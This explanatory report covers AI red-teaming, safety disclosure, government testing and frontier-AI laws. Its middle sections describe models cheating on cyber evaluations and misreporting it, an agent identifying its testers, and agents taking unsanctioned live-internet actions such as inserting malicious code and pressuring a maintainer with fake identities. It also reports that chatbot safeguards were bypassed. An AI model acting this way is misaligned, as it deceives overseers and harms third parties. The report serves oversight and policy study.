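In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether the industry's red teaming was well defined enough to base regulation on. They searched reports and news stories and found six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic, and the 2023 DEF CON contest. For each, they recorded the definition of red teaming, the system under test, the threat model, the testers and their resources, and what happened to the findings. They also classified 104 research papers and analysed public comments submitted to NIST on the subject.

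The six exercises had little in common. Some teams tested once, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Threat models ranged from national security risks to any "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers and contest participants typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the expert exercises ran for six or seven months before release. People with little time tended to return to subjects where failures were easy to find, so harder subjects could go untested.

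The companies differed just as much in what they published. They published examples of harmful outputs from only three of the six exercises, and a full set of attacks only from Anthropic's crowdwork. Reports on crowdwork usually gave the workers' pay, but reports on expert teams did not give their costs, and none of the six exercises had a complete cost reported. Developers often didn't report how they had fixed the problems, so Feffer and colleagues found it difficult to determine whether the fixes were sufficient. Every exercise found problems, but none led a developer to decide against releasing the model.

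The research papers also differed in their methods and the risks they covered. People wrote and checked the attacks in 20 papers, 42 combined this trial and error with AI, 14 used an algorithmic search, and 28 targeted a particular part of a system. Two-thirds of the papers (69) dealt only with what the researchers call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what is harmful. Another 19 dealt only with consentive risks, such as leaks of private data, where the researchers expect everyone to agree. The researchers think dissentive risks receive too much attention.

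One way to report results is to separate outputs that are harmful only in some situations from outputs that are unacceptable in any situation. This distinction is hard to maintain. The second group includes phishing material, yet a company may write fake phishing emails to train its staff. Even in that group, whether an output is harmful often depends on who asked for it.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". But they did not dismiss the practice. In every case, red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They therefore proposed a bank of questions for planning and reporting an exercise:

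- **Before:** Which version will the team test, and with which safeguards? What is the threat model? Why did this weakness take priority over others, and how much risk is acceptable?
- **During:** Who is on the team, and what blind spots might they share? Do their time, money and access resemble a real attacker's? What instructions and tools do they have?
- **After:** What did the exercise cost, and did it meet its own criteria for success? Who will see the report, and why does it withhold certain details? Who must make the fixes, and how will anyone know whether they worked?

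Several of these questions cover more than the findings. For example, a statement of the acceptable risk would have answered Mowshowitz's question about Anthropic's biology threshold. The question bank includes no guidance on scoring the answers, and the researchers called for further work to evaluate and improve the bank. Their sample was small and came from public reports, so it could not show what companies tested or fixed in private.

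### Whether reporting has improved

The best reports now contain much more than those of 2024, but progress has been uneven. In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that a card was "forthcoming", but none had appeared a week later.

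When Google's card did come out, Fortune reported criticism that it was too thin. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. One expert warned that this might leave out versions trained further for tasks such as coding, which can behave quite differently from the original. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, so it published no safety report for it. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is a large improvement.

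The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell to 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, from 58 a year earlier. The 2025 edition added companies and changed some of the criteria, so part of the fall may come from a different and harder test. The index also covers subjects such as training data and computing power, so a developer could report its red teaming well and still get a low score.

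*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* looks more closely at safety evidence, in documents ranging from the GPT-4 card to those for Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. It proposes that an outside reader should be able to follow each step from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, to a safeguard, and to an estimate of the remaining risk. When a step is missing, the card may still be candid and useful, but the reader has to rely on the company's judgement. For example, OpenAI's overview of GPT-6.2 links a decline in jailbreak resistance to a change in the models' refusals but gives no measure of the remaining risk.

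### Outside evaluators and their contracts

Developers increasingly include outsiders' findings in their own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and Google's Argon report has a section on independent testing for each kind of misuse. This brings the results to more readers, but the developer still controls the rest of the document.

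When an outside evaluator publishes its own results, readers can use them to check or dispute the developer's conclusions. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited this estimate when he disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

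Contracts may limit what evaluators can publish. Outsiders who test an unreleased model usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement, since they may see trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required METR to let them review and approve the text, which was not true of METR's other published reports. The disclosure was valuable because readers cannot tell by reading an approved report whether the developer changed anything.

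A developer's right to approve reports before publication can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose outsiders carry out ten evaluations, six of them favourable to the developer. If the developer approves all six favourable reports but only two of the other four, 75% of the published reports will be favourable, compared with 60% of the evaluations. Evaluators may also censor themselves if they depend on the developer for access to its next model.

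A narrower contract could protect real secrets without giving the developer control over the conclusions. It might give the developer two weeks to point out factual errors, trade secrets and dangerous details, and leave all other decisions to the evaluator. It might also let the evaluator mark where it has removed something. The evaluator's right to publish should not depend on the result or on whether the developer releases the model.

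Feffer and colleagues note that internal teams may be reluctant to recommend that their company hold back a model, while outside teams may be willing to recommend it but cannot enforce it. They cite a survey in which 98% of respondents at leading AI laboratories agreed that the laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. That agreement does not settle what outside teams may publish or whether anyone must act on it.

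### Independent researchers

Researchers who have no agreement with the developer report many flaws. They can publish whatever they like, but testing the company's safeguards may break its terms of service, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued. The public may also have no way to check their claims. In the dispute described in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the hacker and the company had no shared definition of a jailbreak and no neutral reviewer to settle the matter.

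In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for responsible disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect those people's accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because a company that promised not to sue could still stop their work by suspending their accounts.

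It is hard to decide who counts as a researcher, because a criminal whose account the company has closed could also claim to be doing research. So under the proposal, companies would let independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who gets protected access, and would offer suspended researchers a fair appeal. A company's promise can't stop a prosecutor from bringing a case. Researchers sought an exemption from the US ban on getting around digital locks, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024. It concluded that the obstacles they described came mostly from other sources, such as companies' terms and account suspensions.

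*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper from a group led by Longpre, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. The form would include details such as the system's version, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, and the policy the behaviour seems to violate. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, and a coordination centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

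The last step is particularly important for jailbreaks because attacks that work on one company's model often work on others, as happened in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. A researcher who tells only one developer may leave several others exposed, but researchers can't reasonably be expected to find the right contact at each company. A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves, however, so the centre would need strong security and should delete or publish reports once they are no longer sensitive.

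### What to withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. People who could not have invented a jailbreak can copy a published one, and publishing a dangerous answer may do harm even after the developer has fixed the weakness that produced it. Publishing attacks can also make them less useful as tests, because developers may train later models on them without making those models safer in general.

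When a company keeps the attacks secret, outsiders can't check whether the judge was right, whether the testers tried more than minor variations of one idea, or whether the fix stops anything beyond the original prompts. Other developers also can't test their own models for the same weakness. Anthropic released its crowdworkers' attacks, which let other groups do this, although those attacks were on research models and mostly did not seek specialist knowledge.

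The argument for secrecy applies to only some of what reports leave out. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many hours the testers spent, how they chose the threat model or how often the judge made mistakes. Feffer and colleagues consider costs fairly safe to publish and useful to outsiders planning their own tests. They also want developers to name important risks that the testers knowingly did not examine. This is somewhat more sensitive because it may show attackers where to look, but a developer can usually name a broad subject without revealing a specific weakness.

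A workable compromise is to publish a summary with all the details that are safe to release and give trusted reviewers the full version. The reviewers could rerun some of the attacks and check a random sample of the judge's verdicts. If they examined 300 randomly chosen attempts that the developer had counted as failures and found no mistakes, they could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the attempts counted as failures had succeeded. They could publish this conclusion without revealing any prompts. This works best if the developer isn't the only one choosing the reviewers and can't block their conclusions.

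Some details of an attack can be published later. Software researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before describing it in public, and AI developers could do the same with jailbreaks after warning other affected companies. This works less well when the attack also affects open-weight models, whose users may never install a fix. In such cases, researchers can describe the general technique and demonstrate it on something harmless, such as a made-up password the model is told to protect.

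Outsiders can also keep the tests private and publish only the scores, as Gray Swan does with parts of its tracker. This lets readers compare companies on the same tests and makes developers less able to train on the answers. Readers still have to trust Gray Swan's choice of attacks and its judge, so private tests also need outside reviewers.

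## Tests run by governments

A government can test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's report. It can ask the developer for access before release, or its investigators can use the public product without identifying themselves to the company. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so investigators can test one without asking permission or hiding who they are.

| | Access before release | Covert test of a public product |
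|---|---|---|
| Developer's role | Agrees to the test and supplies the model | Doesn't know about the test |
| What testers attack | An unreleased version, sometimes with safeguards switched off | The product that customers use, including its account monitoring |
| What they can learn | What the model can do and which safeguards fail, while there is still time for a fix | Whether a customer could get harmful help |
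| Main weakness | The developer can refuse or set conditions, and the product may change before release | The public already has the product, and testers can't see why a safeguard failed |

A covert test also prevents a developer from making special preparations for official testers.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to examine malicious uses of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the investigators used usage statistics to identify ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the four most used platforms as of April 2026. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to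 cause economic harm. They then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and randomly gave each platform a letter from A to D to stand for its name in the results.

All four platforms produced plans that the investigators considered feasible, each in less than 12 hours. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's summary of the tests, the prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators got past these with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, and also found mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions misplaced roads in one case.

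ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform only once. A single failure is weak evidence of how often a platform would fail, since even one that fails only 5% of such tests could have failed this one. The four failures together are more informative. If every platform had the same chance *p* of failing, the chance of four failures in four tests would be *p*⁴, which is below 5% for any *p* under about 0.47. On that assumption, investigators like these would succeed at least about half the time.

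GAO acknowledges that the information in the plans was not new, but argues that the platforms saved time by combining it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. To test this claim, investigators would need a comparison group of people with similar skills who worked on the same scenarios with a search engine but no chatbot, and the agency's summary does not describe such a group.

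Suppose 20 people used chatbots and finished in ten hours on average, while 20 others used only a search engine. If the second group needed 15 hours, the safeguards would still have failed, but the chatbots would have given an attacker little extra help. If the second group needed six weeks, or produced much worse plans, the chatbots would have made a large difference. Without such a comparison, it's also hard to separate the chatbots' contribution from the investigators' own skill. The agency notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

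The 12-hour figure also seems to leave out the work of checking the plans, for which the investigators needed surveillance and expert advice. An attacker without that knowledge would have to do similar checks or risk acting on a faulty plan.

The agency did not disclose which platform produced which result, and it redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse. This makes it harder for an attacker to choose the weakest platform but also prevents customers from comparing the platforms. The companies could ask the agency for its findings.

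According to Mascaro, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. ABC News reports that all four companies told the agency they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

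The public release came on November 18, about seven months after the tests, so all the companies had had time to make changes. Google's objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the newer models would do better. The agency could find out by repeating the tests. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks.

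### UK AISI's access and safeguard tests

UK AISI does much of its testing with developers' cooperation. Its blog describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The institute has also tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model would act against its developer's intentions. In 2026 it began publishing lessons from attacks on the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

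Cooperation with developers gives testers access that customers can't get. For its cyber tests, the institute can switch off developers' classifiers, which would otherwise block the hacking it wants to measure. But developers still control how much access it gets. In its 2026 tests of cheating, the institute did not have full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

When the institute tests safeguards, it measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of evaluations, says this time rose about fortyfold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The experts still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

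This is good evidence that some developers' safeguards improved, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a serious attacker, who would readily spend several hours. The trend also doesn't show that all developers improved, since a company that invests little in safeguards may make no progress from one model to the next. The times can't be compared with the 27 and 100 hours that Anthropic's paid testers needed, because the testers, questions and success criteria were different.

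Expert time is also a less reliable measure once attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, as UK AISI did in February 2026 with boundary point jailbreaking.

### Models that cheat on tests

Government testers also need to know whether a model completed a task in the intended way. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. In the institute's cyber tests, a model must find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, called a flag, by hacking a simulated system. Some models searched the internet for the solution, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the testing software for the answer.

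The institute used a language model to check the record of each run for attempts to cheat. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives the rates for the five models, each with 475 runs. The last column converts these rates into approximate numbers of runs.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
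| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

The true rates may be higher because the reviewing model can miss cases. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small and could be due to chance. The institute found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and it suspects that the rate depends largely on how the developer trains the model.

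Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model finds 50 of 100 flags but copies eight of them from solutions online. Testers who don't notice will report a score of 50, though the model found only 42 by itself. It might have found some of the other eight without help, but testers can't tell from this test how many.

Testers can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When the institute asked models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

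The institute therefore reviews records by hand before it publishes capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated any of these results. If each record took 15 minutes to read, one person would need about 119 hours, or three working weeks, to review 475 runs of a single model. The institute warns that outside testers may not have time for such checks if developers release models faster.

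A model may also work out who is testing it. In April 2026 the institute reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. The agent had also inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Unsanctioned actions during a test

One week after UK AISI published its findings on cheating, it discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, which compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for agents to attack). The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

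In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages explaining to others working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

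Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run out of 35. Some agents built on what earlier ones had done, so the runs were not independent and these figures don't give a reliable rate for either model.

The activity began on July 25, but nobody noticed until July 28, when security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the test within about an hour. They had no system designed to watch the agents as they worked.

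The institute identifies several causes. The agents persisted at a hard task, errors in some of the instructions led them to believe that they could not solve it within the rules, and nobody had told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection. The errors do not fully explain the behavior, since it also occurred in some runs where the agents had everything they needed. The institute could not determine whether the agents understood that they were affecting real people or thought that everything was part of the exercise.

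The incident shows how realism and safety conflict in government testing. A hacker has internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. But a model with its filters off and an open connection can harm people who never agreed to take part. The institute had accepted this risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. It already had a warning. Its findings on cheating describe a model that, faced with an impossible task, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems.

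After the incident, the institute said it would restrict internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also planned an outside review by METR. In September it reported results from simulated supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulating the attacks protects bystanders, but a model may recognise that it is being tested.

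Developers have had similar problems. Hiru News reports that Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, shortly after OpenAI reported the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An institute that tests models without their usual filters therefore needs strong security.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

In the United States, CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, according to Reuters' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) connects the announcement to officials' growing alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. The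 agreements fulfilled a promise the Trump administration made in July 2025.

The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security carries them out. Its members come from several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The range of members matters because a specialist in nuclear or biological weapons may have knowledge that a company's testers lack, including classified information. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do if a model performed badly.

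The Commerce Department took the announcement offline within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the agency gave no explanation. The removal left outsiders with less information about the agreements, but it doesn't show that they ended.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up another voluntary route for testing, with national security agencies in charge. The law firm WilmerHale describes the process in WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*:

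1. The agencies create classified benchmarks to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government to assess whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release.
4. Selected "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, may also get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

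The order does not require developers to obtain a licence or submit to tests, and it gives the government no veto over a release. Developers who take part still decide when to release their models.

Accounts differ on when the 30 days begin. WilmerHale and CIO Dive describe access before release in general, while Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* describes access up to 30 days before release to the trusted partners. The difference could matter for a model like the first Mythos, which Anthropic gave to a few organisations before releasing a version to the public. If the government got access before the trusted partners, officials could find a serious problem before anyone else outside the company had the model.

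An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Trump had been due to sign it on May 21 but decided not to, saying it could get in the way of America's lead over China. Technology executives and some of his advisers had objected that 90 days was too long. The administration had also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

Thirty days may be enough for a short series of attacks on safeguards, but it leaves little time to check results by hand, have the developer make repairs and then retest. UK AISI's difficulties with cheating suggest that a rushed test could give a misleading result even when the testers are skilled.

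Industry groups praised the voluntary approach, which may encourage companies to cooperate and lets them protect trade secrets. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to make the protections mandatory. Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but favoured going further. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems.

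### The framework that followed

The order gave agencies 60 days to decide which models the government should seek to test. On August 4, a few days after that deadline, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed a group of companies that reportedly included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* calls the framework final in its headline but refers to the "latest draft" in its text, so it is unclear whether the government had settled the details.

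It's also unclear which companies joined the new framework. A company can attend a briefing without agreeing to submit a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the tests at the White House shortly before the briefing, which shows interest but not that OpenAI used the new process. Companies with existing CAISI agreements may not have joined either, because they could continue to work with CAISI outside the new framework.

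Officials told the companies that the tests would exclude open-weight models, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. This is a large gap, because developers can't recall open-weight models after release, so testing them beforehand matters most.

In 2026, UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the delay was six to ten months. A dangerous ability that the government finds in a closed model may therefore appear in a freely available one within months. Governments can still test open-weight models after release. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which was less capable at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models.

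### What governments publish and what they change

Governments differ in how much they reveal. UK AISI publishes some of its methods and testing software, and it released both a summary and a technical report on its July incident. The GAO published its overall findings but withheld details that would identify a platform or help an attacker. The benchmarks under the June order are classified. In August, a White House official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or which measures it would use.

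Like developers, the US government withholds more than the case for secrecy justifies. Without revealing any attacks, it could publish how many models it tested, what kinds of risk it examined and how often it asked for a repair.

Politics may also affect which results become public. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an unpublished report on a US government red-teaming exercise. One anonymous participant suspected that officials had suppressed the report because of political resistance to work on diversity and inclusion. Another possible explanation is that the government's priorities had moved towards AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. Neither explanation is established, but the case shows that governments, like companies, can withhold inconvenient results.

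There is some evidence that government tests lead to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. There is much less public evidence that a test has delayed or stopped a release. But a developer might fix a problem or postpone a launch without announcing the reason, so the tests may have more influence than the public evidence suggests.

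Amazon's researchers, not government testers, found the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards may have influenced the model's return. The suspension also showed that the government has powers outside the voluntary framework. Ten days after Trump signed an order that gave officials no veto over releases, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

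In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of U.S. senators recognised that frontier models pose serious security risks but criticised the administration's approach as "ad hoc and unpredictable". They argued that this approach gives customers more reason to choose open-weight models from China. The voluntary tests do not cover those models.

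## What the law requires developers to report

The US government's tests are voluntary, but some laws require developers to report on their models. These laws create four duties that people often confuse. A developer may have to send the government its red-team results, publish a risk summary with its own conclusions about how dangerous the model is, report incidents such as the theft of a model's weights, or submit to an outside audit.

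Suppose a red team finds a universal jailbreak two weeks before a release and the developer repairs it. Under a duty to report red-team results, the developer would have to tell the government about the jailbreak. In a risk summary, the developer might mention it in one sentence, or conclude only that the safeguards are adequate. The developer would have no incident to report, because nobody outside the company had used the jailbreak. An auditor would check whether the company handled the finding as its safety policy promised. The developer could therefore comply with risk-summary, incident-reporting and audit requirements without telling the government or the public about the jailbreak.

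### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 imposed the first of these duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. The order applied to companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

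A common estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below the order's general threshold.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their ownership and protection of model weights, their red-team results, and what they had done in response to those results. Until NIST issued guidance on red teaming, the reports had to cover any tests of four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order didn't require companies to run these tests.

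In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report information, "especially AI safety test results", to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also ran a pilot survey that year. The government did not publish the companies' answers, and the Act generally protects confidential business information submitted under it, so outsiders can't tell how detailed the reports were or whether officials acted on them.

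In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would send questions on the subjects covered by the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, including operators of very large computing clusters.

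The Commerce Department never issued a final reporting rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting programme but left the Defense Production Act in place. Since then, no general federal law has required developers to send the government their red-team results.

### The European Union's testing duty

Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing so that they can identify and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model above would therefore fall under this requirement, although its training used less than a fifth of the compute threshold in the American order.

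A provider must keep technical documentation of its evaluation methods and results, including any internal or external red teaming, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. It must also report serious incidents to the office without undue delay. These obligations do not require the provider to publish its red-team results.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these short provisions into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that its measures are adequate.

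Signatories send the AI Office a "model report" by the time they release a model in the EU. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report describes the model, the risks the provider identified, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. It includes any reports from independent outside evaluators. Under the code, providers must involve such evaluators unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or a proper search finds no one qualified.

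The code also requires testers to try to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the relevant threat model realistically could. They must have enough time to do this, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. A provider that had two employees try a few prompts for an afternoon would have trouble meeting this standard, even if it reported the results in full.

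Deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. They publish summaries of their model reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delays to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and did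 not postpone the duty to test general-purpose models.

### Three state laws on one pattern

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force. All three focus on risk summaries and incident reports, and none requires a developer to hand over its full red-team results.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new or substantially changed model, large developers must publish a transparency report that summarises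 their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. An incident can also involve a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation.

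New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops that ban and largely follows California's approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

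Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's definitions and thresholds closely track those in California's law and New York's amended one. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that developers must tell the state's emergency management agency and attorney general about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fines match New York's.

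The main difference is that Illinois requires an annual audit. Developers must hire an independent third party to check their compliance, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit and framework provisions take effect a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information, so developers may not have to write much that is new. That information includes the model's intended uses and restrictions and, for large developers, the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. It doesn't specifically include the number of attacks, the testers' hours or the judge's error rate, so a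 card could meet the legal requirement and still omit most of what a reader needs to interpret a red-team result.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered matters such as workforce development and AI literacy. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23.

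The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A public safety framework, registration, quarterly reports on internal use and an annual audit |
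| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

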